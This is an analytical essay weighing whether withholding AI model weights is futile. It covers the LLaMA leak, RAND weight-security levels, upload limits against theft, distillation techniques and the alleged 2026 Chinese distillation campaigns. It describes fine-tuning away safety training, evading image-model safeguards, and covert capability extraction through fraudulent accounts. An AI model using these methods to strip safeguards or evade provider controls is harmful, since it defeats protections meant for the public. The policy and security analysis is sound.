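# Is withholding AI model weights futile? Leaks, fast followers and the spread of capabilities

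## The claim that withholding weights is futile

In the debate over whether AI companies should publish the weights of their models, the futility argument holds that withholding them delays the spread of capabilities by a few months at most. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Proponents argue that thieves steal weights, rivals copy or rebuild the model, and foreign developers publish models of their own, while researchers, small firms and others who obey the rules go without access to the weights. Critics answer that a delay of a few months can be worthwhile, and that the spread of a capability depends partly on what developers choose to publish.

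### Weights, openness and irreversibility

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations, and a large model has billions of them. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights using a vast body of examples, and they end up storing most of what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the finished weights are a computer file, which can be copied for almost nothing.

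The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers use an app or send requests through a programming interface, and they see only the answers. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, block an account, and fix a fault for every user at once. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the developer withholds everything else. Most developers withhold the training data and training code, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) prefers "open-weight" to the looser "open source". Nobody can reproduce the model from scratch without the data and code, but the weights are enough to run and change it.

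People change a model mostly by fine-tuning, a short period of further training on new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, or a university to handle a language that the developer neglected. The same technique can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. It adds that unskilled users need not do this themselves, because a capable team can strip the safeguards once and post the altered version for everyone else.

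Publication is also final. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, pointed out that a developer can stop further downloads from the sites that host its weights but cannot revoke the copies people already have, which can be passed on through peer-to-peer networks. The French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7B through one such network, BitTorrent. NTIA, the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, cited the case in its 2024 report on open weights and remarked that the protocol's purpose is to escape control by any one party. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from the big hosting sites still puts off many casual users,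 though it does not stop motivated ones.

### The argument and its premises

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a well-known version of this argument in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He was answering people who wanted American companies to close their models to keep them from China. He argued that this would not work because adversaries are good at espionage and a model that fits on a thumb drive is easy to steal. He said closing the models would instead hurt the United States and its allies, because a few large companies and America's adversaries would have the leading models, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would not.

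In July 2026 a group of technology companies from the United States and elsewhere warned, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, that closed models "can be breached" and that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". *On transparent AI cyber protections*, another open letter from 2026, concerned access to a closed model rather than its weights. Its signatories, who use AI models for security audits, objected to the limits that the American developer Anthropic had put on cyber uses of its Fable model. They argued that those limits hinder defenders while Chinese open-weight models are "only months behind the best American models".

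Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Several routes lead to a substitute, meaning another model good enough for the same purpose. Somebody can steal the weights, train a new model on the old one's outputs (distillation), rebuild the model independently, or publish a competing one.
2. At least one of these routes will open soon.
3. The delay until then is too short to matter.
4. The cost of the restriction falls mainly on legitimate users.

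Therefore the developer should publish.

The conclusion depends on every one of the premises. If theft were the only route, a developer could answer the argument by spending more on security. If there were many routes but all took years, the restriction would hold for years, and few people would call that futile. If legitimate users lost little by waiting, even a small gain in safety would justify withholding the weights.

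The weakest step is usually the one from "a substitute will come" to "the delay is worthless". Suppose that publishing a model adds harm of size *h* each month until a substitute appears after *L* months, and that the substitute would have led to the same harm from then on. Publication then adds *h* × *L* in total. If *L* is six months, that total could be trivial or grave, depending on *h*. Knowing that a substitute will eventually arrive is not enough to determine either *h* or *L*.

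The same calculation applies to benefits. If legitimate users would gain *b* each month from having the weights, a restriction deprives them of *b* × *L*, so a short delay withholds little benefit as well as preventing little harm. This puts premises 3 and 4 in some tension, because if six months is too short for anyone to prepare defences, it is also not very long for a university to wait.

Proponents can reply, drawing on Zuckerberg's letter, that the delay need not be the same for everyone. An intelligence service that steals the weights has them at once, while the university has to wait until somebody publishes. In that case, the restriction burdens honest users more than the adversary. But this argument applies only to adversaries who can steal the weights. A government with a stolen model has little reason to share it with petty criminals, so the restriction may keep the model from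 them for as long as it does from the university.

Some institutions already treat the delay as useful. NTIA recommended that the US government measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model reaching a new capability and an open-weight model matching it, because restricting weights works best before any open model has that capability. Z.AI, which publishes its models, also used a delay. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited dual-use risks when it released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners and then to a wider set of users, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer that accepted premise 3 without qualification would have had no reason to stage the release this way.

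Another difficulty is that premise 2 is a forecast. If a developer withholds its weights and a rival then publishes something equivalent, the developer has lost some months but can still publish. It cannot take the weights back if it publishes them wrongly believing that a rival was about to do so. When the forecast is doubtful and the capability dangerous, this difference counts in favour of waiting, even if the forecast is more likely right than wrong.

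Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, criticises the argument but accepts a good part of it. In late July 2026, amid reports that some US officials were considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models, he set out Anthropic's position, writing that such a ban would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". That is close to premise 4. But he still wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, because guardrails on open models are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw released weights.

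Amodei's main example was biology, where a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while the defence takes years to build. The example supports his case less than it seems to, because a delay of months would not leave enough time to build that defence. It supports withholding the capability for a long time, but whether anyone can do that is the point in dispute. Anthropic also sells access to closed models and would gain from limits on open ones, though Amodei denies that he ever aimed to shield US companies from competition.

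### Marginal risk

The two sides disagree about what researchers and officials call the marginal risk of a release, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues brought the idea to the centre of the debate in February 2024 with a procedure for estimating it. The analyst names a misuse and the people likely to attempt it, establishes how much of it already happens and what defences exist, and then looks for evidence that open models make it worse. Finally, the analyst assesses how easy it would be to build new defences and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

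The paper applied this procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. It also assessed two cases of its own. It judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. It judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, after which people with no expertise could produce such pictures, and the developer's safeguards were easy to get round. Both judgements describe the models of early 2024, and the one about software flaws rested on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Still, the contrast between the two cases means that futility has to be shown separately for each capability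 and kind of misuse, rather than for open weights in general.

NTIA adopted the concept of marginal risk in July 2024 and made it stricter. A risk counted as marginal only if it exceeded the risks from closed-weight models, from other technologies such as search engines, and from models whose weights were already public. The agency found too little evidence under that test either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future, so the fact sheet it issued with its report called for monitoring (NTIA, 2024).

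In these terms, the futility argument is a claim that the marginal risk of publishing is near zero. Tse and colleagues accept the underlying logic that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. NTIA compared a new release with weights that were public at the time, but people who argue from futility often compare it with weights they expect to be public in six months, or with copies they expect a foreign government to steal. Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical baselines of this kind, but the analyst then has to state and defend the forecast as an assumption. Low marginal risk can be measured against today's models, but against next year's it has to be predicted, and the prediction is only as good as the evidence about leaks, copying, costs and competitors.

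The case of the sexual images shows another way the argument for futility can go wrong. Many of the image models could run on a phone or a laptop, and Kapoor and colleagues concluded that stopping their spread was generally not feasible. But restricting those models was futile because developers had already published them, which does not show that withholding them beforehand would have been futile.

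A marginal risk near zero is not enough to decide what a developer should do. Kapoor and colleagues say explicitly that their procedure does not weigh the added risk against the added benefit. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another, and Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk can build up over many releases.

### Who is doing the withholding

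"Withholding is futile" can mean that one developer's restraint is futile, that one country's restriction is futile, or that any restriction is. People conflate these claims, but they need very different evidence.

One developer's restraint is futile if a single rival has a comparable model and is willing to publish it, which is often easy to show. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considered too dangerous to release. The complaint about Anthropic's cyber limits is similar, since its signatories could point to other models they were using every day.

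A country's restriction binds all developers under its law, so the claim that the restriction is futile can't rest on what a domestic rival would release. It has to rest on theft, or on developers abroad who can build models near the frontier (the most capable models that anyone has released) and who keep publishing them. NTIA conceded much of this when it wrote that the effectiveness of restrictions on weights depends in significant part on international alignment. The companies' warning about innovation moving overseas is also an objection to the United States acting alone, and it would be much weaker if other countries adopted the same rule.

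Showing that any restriction is futile requires finding ways capabilities would spread even if the leading developers and their governments all agreed to withhold weights. Theft could be one, and another could be a fall in the cost of rebuilding a model to a level small groups can afford. Competitors' open releases do not count, because the agreement would stop them.

Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and each releases its weights on the grounds that the other is about to. Each is right that holding back alone would achieve nothing, but if both held back, neither model's weights would be available. The two releases therefore don't prove that capabilities spread whatever anyone does, since both resulted from the developers' own decisions.

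Zuckerberg was objecting to a national policy, but his reason, theft, would apply however many countries joined in. His argument is therefore broader than the companies' argument about innovation overseas, though it applies only to adversaries able to carry out the theft. Amodei's proposal makes sense only if the most sweeping claim is false. He accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because AI-made biological weapons threaten it too. That may be too hopeful, but it is a judgement about what governments will agree to, and past leaks and rival releases cannot refute it.

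## Leaks and theft of model weights

The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked to the public in March 2023, a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers and sixteen months before Zuckerberg argued that weights are easy to steal. The leak is good evidence that a developer can lose control of its weights, but weaker evidence about theft from a guarded server, because Meta had been giving copies to outsiders.

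### The LLaMA leak

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) describes a model in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, or individual weights. Meta wanted researchers without large computing resources to be able to study such models. People at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. The licence allowed only noncommercial research.

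On Friday 3 March, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link for downloading the weights of Meta's model. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the link spread quickly and that someone asked Meta to add it to the company's GitHub page. *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, in Vice, reported that this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the decision to share the model with researchers.

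Meta then tried to have the copies removed. On 20 March it sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright notice naming a single repository (Meta, 2023), and GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 connected repositories. But GitHub could not delete the copies that users shared directly between their own computers by torrent.

In June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg that the leak had been predictable and that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, and whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through a programming interface or on Meta's own systems. Either arrangement would have kept the weights under Meta's control but limited some research. The senators acknowledged that having the full model allows kinds of testing that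 closed systems do not readily permit.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who went looking for it. His criticism, that the restriction hindered honest users rather than malicious ones, was probably fair for the first few days. It became less fair as hobbyists and academics very quickly began using the weights.

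Memory was the first obstacle to running LLaMA on a laptop. At two bytes per weight, the 13-billion-parameter version took up 26 GB, more than most laptops could spare. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, which stores each weight in four bits, or half a byte. This technique, called quantization, reduced the memory needed to about 6.5 GB, with some loss of accuracy. *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) includes a timeline according to which Gerganov had LLaMA running at a practical speed on a MacBook, without a graphics processor, by 18 March.

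Fine-tuning became cheap at the same time, thanks to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a square grid of *d* × *d* weights in a model, LoRA trains two thin grids, one *d* × *r* and the other *r* × *d*, and adds their product to the original. If *d* is 4,096 and *r* is 8, there are 65,536 numbers to train instead of about 16.8 million. On 13 March researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that they had trained to follow instructions, partly on another model's outputs. The programmer Eric Wang used LoRA to do this training within hours on one consumer graphics card. By the end of the month a group from several universities had built a chatbot, Vicuna, for about $300. People could also share the small LoRA grids without redistributing Meta's original weights.

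### The "no moat" memo

The timeline came from an internal Google memo that somebody had shared on a public chat server. Fortune (2023) identified its author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at the company. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors, because outsiders were solving in weeks problems that Google was still working on. He also gave an early version of the futility argument, writing that the companies' control over how people used their models was "a fiction" because anyone with a forbidden purpose could choose a free model instead.

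Sernau's cost comparisons understate what it took to build the outsiders' models. The $300 for Vicuna and the $100 for Koala, a similar chatbot from Berkeley, covered only the fine-tuning of LLaMA. Meta had already paid for the training that gave LLaMA most of its ability, and Sernau himself described LLaMA as the first really capable model the open-source community had got hold of. He also conceded that the evaluation behind Vicuna's supposed parity with Google's Bard was suspect. In Koala's test, people preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time, but that figure counts every tie in Koala's favour.

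Sernau predicted that open models would eventually surpass those of Google and OpenAI unless the companies changed course, and that people would not pay for a restricted model when a comparable one was free. SemiAnalysis, which published the memo, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they disagreed with him. More than three years later, open models have not overtaken closed ones. The security auditors who protested against Anthropic's cyber limits in 2026 wanted fuller use of a closed model, even though they could download Chinese open-weight models for free. They judged those models to be months behind.

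Sernau was right that Meta would benefit from having everyone build on its design. In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, and offered the weights to the public itself. He was also right that a user refused by one company could often find a free alternative. However, his main example of a free alternative was a model that leaked because its developer had distributed it, so it is weak evidence about models that developers keep to themselves.

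### Other leaks and the number of copies

In October 2022, intruders broke into the systems of NovelAI, a small company selling AI tools for writing stories and making images. Its image-generation model and source code then appeared online as a torrent. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model under the name "miqu". Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, confirmed it was a quantized copy of an older Mistral model and said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

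In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research institute RAND (2024) counted one known leak of a leading model, or arguably two, citing LLaMA and the Mistral model. In both cases, the developer had given the weights to people outside the company, so neither leak involved weights that a leading laboratory held only on its own guarded servers.

That count ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover the closed models of 2025 and 2026. Even an up-to-date count would be a poor guide to secret theft. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND adds that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. An absence of reports is better evidence about public leaks, because anyone can download a publicly leaked model and compare its answers with those of the closed model.

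A model like LLaMA differs from one kept on a few guarded servers partly in how many people could leak it. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, this is 18% for 20 recipients, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500. Real recipients differ in how careful they are, and a developer can watch its own staff more closely than a customer's. Still, vetting applicants one at a time may not be enough, because a leak from a large group can be likely even when each member is unlikely to leak the weights.

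Some of RAND's experts wanted laboratories to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that laboratories can ease the conflict by giving staff a restricted software interface that lets them work with a model without being able to copy it. Outside researchers could use a similar arrangement, which is roughly what the senators asked Meta about.

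### How size becomes time

Keeping the weights in a few places also lets a developer use their size to slow down a theft. The 65 billion parameters of the largest LLaMA, at two bytes each, make a file of 130 GB. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, takes up 1,400 GB even at half a byte each. Both would fit on a portable drive, so Zuckerberg's remark about thumb drives is right about size, but a thief still has to get the file onto the drive. If the weights never leave a data centre where guards control which devices come in, the thief has to send them out over a network, and the developer can limit how fast that network carries data.

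If a connection carries at most *R* bytes a second, a file of *S* bytes needs at least *S*/*R* seconds to get through it.

| Limit on outgoing data | 130 GB file | 1.4 TB file |
|---|---|---|
| 125 MB per second (a one-gigabit line) | 17 minutes | 3 hours |
| 1 MB per second | 36 hours | 16 days |
| 100 kB per second | 15 days | 162 days |

An upload limit can be enough to protect model weights even if copying remains possible, because stretching a theft from minutes to weeks gives staff time to notice and stop it. A long enough delay would also leave the thief with an outdated model. Such limits are practical because a language model mostly sends out text, which is tiny compared with the weights. The researcher Roy Rinberg and his co-authors report that Anthropic has adopted upload limits for this reason.

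The method is harder to apply to a busy service. If the service sends out a million tokens (fragments of words) a second, at about four bytes each, its legitimate output is 4 MB a second, or 1.4 TB in four days. A limit on total traffic high enough to allow all of those answers would also be high enough to let the weights out, so the developer has to set limits for smaller groups of machines or inspect what is going out. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this defence. Some considered it extremely useful and easy to reconcile with ordinary use, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

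A limit at the data centre also does not protect copies kept elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said laboratories still sometimes stored weights on researchers' hardware and laptops, though this was becoming less common.

### RAND's security levels

Whether theft makes a restriction futile depends on which thieves the developer can keep out. For its report, RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their judgements to define five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should be able to stop.

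| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Standard commercial security products, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Interfaces that resist copying, restricted access, monitoring of insiders |
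| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output, isolated storage, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from outside networks except for production use, eight independent layers of security |

Each level includes the defences of the levels below it. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 required, but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 defences would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Reaching it would require new hardware and probably the help of national security agencies, and some of the work could take years.

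As of 2026, SL5 is still a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) sets out initial requirements for data centres that could plausibly withstand such operations. Its target date is 2028 or 2029, and this first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing because developers have to plan those years ahead. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, calls for a national programme to reach SL5, so that the United States has the option of protecting AI systems from the most capable states if that becomes strategically important.

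Outsiders have little information about how much progress individual laboratories have made on security. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk said the information was not public and gave a personal estimate. The 2028 or 2029 target suggests that a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states could still succeed against a leading laboratory today. This does not mean that an ordinary criminal group could, because the defences against such groups are much less demanding and RAND's experts thought that many organisations already had a good number of them in place.

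### A leak to everyone and a theft by one state

A public leak makes further restriction of that model nearly pointless. After 3 March 2023, Meta could refuse an applicant for LLaMA, but the applicant could download the same files elsewhere. RAND excludes public models from its analysis because there is no value in guarding one copy of something anyone can have. But a developer whose model leaks through a customer or research partner can still keep the next one on its own servers. The LLaMA leak is a reason not to share weights widely and expect them to stay private. A developer could respond to it by sharing fewer copies as easily as by publishing the weights.

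If an intelligence service secretly steals the weights, the restriction fails against that state but still works against nearly everyone else. The service has good reasons not to publish the model, since doing so would alert the developer and give the state's rivals the same advantage. The theft also yields only one version of the model. The service has to steal again when a better one appears, and by then the developer may have improved its security.

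Zuckerberg's argument is therefore strongest for the most capable states, at least until some laboratory reaches SL5. Even with those states, the risk of theft is a weak reason to publish, because publishing guarantees the weights to a state that only might have stolen them, and also gives them to criminals who could not have. Zuckerberg answers that allies, start-ups and universities get them too. Those benefits may justify publication, but the developer would have to weigh them against the harm whether or not theft was likely.

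The distinction between a leak and a theft depends on the thief's motives as well as the method. The people who broke into NovelAI published what they took, so a theft became a public leak. A criminal group might sell a stolen model to many buyers, and a government might pass one to domestic companies that later publish models based on it. In those cases, many people besides the thief would gain the withheld capabilities, though perhaps only after a delay.

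Instead of weights, thieves can take the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some of it can be passed on in a short conversation, so a developer cannot lock it away like a file. Sernau had written in his memo that Google's researchers kept leaving for other companies and taking what they knew with them. Methods are therefore probably harder to keep secret than weights. But unlike a thief with the weights, a rival that learns the methods still has to find the data and pay for the computing needed to train a model.

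## Distillation: training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The technique matters to the futility argument because it requires no leak or break-in. Anyone who buys access to a closed model receives outputs that could be used to train a student, and some buyers may be competitors.

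### How distillation works

The developer first gathers prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, or has a model write variations on a few examples. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the replies. A reply may include a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a problem before it answers. The developer then filters the replies by comparing them with known solutions, running code against tests, or having another model grade them, and fine-tunes the student on the prompts and replies that remain.

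The fine-tuning objective depends on how much of the teacher the developer can see. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the developer can see all the teacher's probabilities, *p*_T, it can train the student's probabilities, *p*_S, to match them by minimising

Σ_t Σ_v *p*_T(*v* | *x*, *y*_<t) · log [ *p*_T(*v* | *x*, *y*_<t) / *p*_S(*v* | *x*, *y*_<t) ]

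Here *x* is the prompt, *y*_<t is the text before position *t*, and *v* runs over the whole vocabulary. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and positive otherwise. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised this kind of matching in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

A developer that sees only the teacher's text minimises a simpler quantity:

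−Σ_t log *p*_S(*y*_t | *x*, *y*_<t)

Training on the teacher's text pushes the student to give a high probability to each token the teacher wrote. Averaged over many replies sampled from the teacher, this objective differs from matching the teacher's full probabilities only by an amount that does not depend on the student, so both lead towards the same result. But text carries less information per token. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 60%, another 30% and a third 10%. Matching probabilities uses all three numbers at once. Training on text uses only the token the teacher happened to write, so the student needs many samples to learn the proportions.

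A closed service usually permits only the second method because it sends customers text. Some services have also supplied probabilities for a handful of likely tokens, but a full set would contain many thousands of numbers for every token. Few customers need that much data, and supplying it would make copying easier. Matching probabilities is also awkward when two models divide text into different tokens, as models from rival companies often do. Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher can read all of its probabilities.

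### Copying style and copying reasoning

Stanford's Alpaca, released in March 2023, showed how little the text-only method could cost. The team started from 175 tasks written by people and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generate 52,000 more instructions with answers for under $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on them cost less than $100. In blind comparisons, five team members preferred Alpaca's replies 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

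Later in 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, gave reasons to distrust such comparisons. The team fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data, much of it ChatGPT's replies. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge and other abilities, the fine-tuned models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They picked up its fluent and confident style, which the crowd workers mistook for accuracy. Adding imitation data barely improved the models, but starting from a larger base model (the model before fine-tuning) did help.

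Two results from early 2025 were much more favourable to distillation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on them. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers, worked far less well for a model this small. A base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained this way solved only 47%.

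The other result, *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), needed only 1,000 examples. The researchers collected about 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. Fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models on them took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. The model then solved 15 of 30 AIME problems, up from 8, and 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer. Training on 1,000 questions picked at random produced a score of 11, and training on all 59,000 produced 16. Thirty problems is a small test, but the gain was large, and most of it came from careful selection.

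These findings are compatible because the experiments tried to transfer different things. A model that lacks thousands of separate facts won't learn them from examples that never mention them. But a habit such as breaking a problem into steps and checking the result helps with problems the student model has never seen, so a few good demonstrations can be enough to teach it. The teacher models of 2023 also gave mostly finished answers, while those of 2025 included the reasoning that led to them.

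The student models had also improved. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that Qwen's original training had already included much reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples mainly taught the model to use what it had learned. LLaMA had much less to draw on. Even in 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation data aimed at one type of question improved answers to that type. Distillation therefore works best for skills that the examples cover and the base model can almost perform already.

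### The campaigns alleged in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of extracting capabilities from its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the laboratories allegedly gained access through resellers. OpenAI and Google also complained of distillation that month, and Lawfare reported that Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

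Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported far larger numbers. Anthropic gives no total for the five campaigns it counted, but they add up to about 190 million exchanges.

| Accused developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
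| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the transcripts to train three generations of its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning text it had already captured. Claude also graded answers and helped to build training software, so the totals include uses other than strict imitation.

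The number of exchanges can overstate the number of training examples, because one programming session can involve dozens of exchanges and filtering may discard many of them. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges in February seem few compared with the 800,000 examples it had drawn from its own R1, though s1 needed only 1,000 examples. The counts show extensive activity, but they don't measure how much any student model improved.

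Anthropic has more specific evidence of who was responsible. In February it said it had traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said it had caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot inspect the account data behind these claims, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people explain its rivals' success.

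The US government has since made the same accusation, in a joint advisory issued on 8 September by the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said the activity dated from at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, as quoted in WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

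### The Chinese reply

Most of the public denials have come from the Chinese government. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked them about the advisory, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to the country's own scientific strength.

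The Commerce Ministry gave a longer answer, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique that model developers use everywhere, and said American companies' own reports showed them distilling Chinese models extensively. It accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect a few companies' interests and a monopoly on computing power.

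The claim about American companies has some support. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the American laboratory Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The Tom's Hardware article adds that OpenAI and Anthropic arguably trained their own models on pirated books and unlicensed web articles.

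Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to covert copying through fake accounts, which violates its terms. The ministry's reply does not discuss the fake accounts in detail, but it calls the regional limits in some American companies' terms unfair. Chinese officials were a little more accommodating in private. At a July meeting in Chengdu, they told US officials they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted in a Reuters investigation published by Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

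This dispute is about permission, but whether withholding weights is futile depends on how much of the followers' progress relies on the transcripts. Permission makes little difference, because a student model learns the same things from a given set of transcripts whether its developer bought them honestly or with a stolen credit card.

### How much followers owe to distillation

Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. By April 2025, Alibaba researchers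 had described a more systematic process in which OpenAI models wrote material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. They can save a good answer and train the student model on it many times without paying the teacher model's provider again. The documents show that the practice is common, but they mostly concern selected skills in smaller systems and don't measure its effect on China's leading models.

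People close to the matter disagree about that effect. The US official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese laboratories' advances depended on extraction "in significant part", and used this to argue for keeping limits on chip sales to China. All of these sources have an interest in the answer, and none published a calculation.

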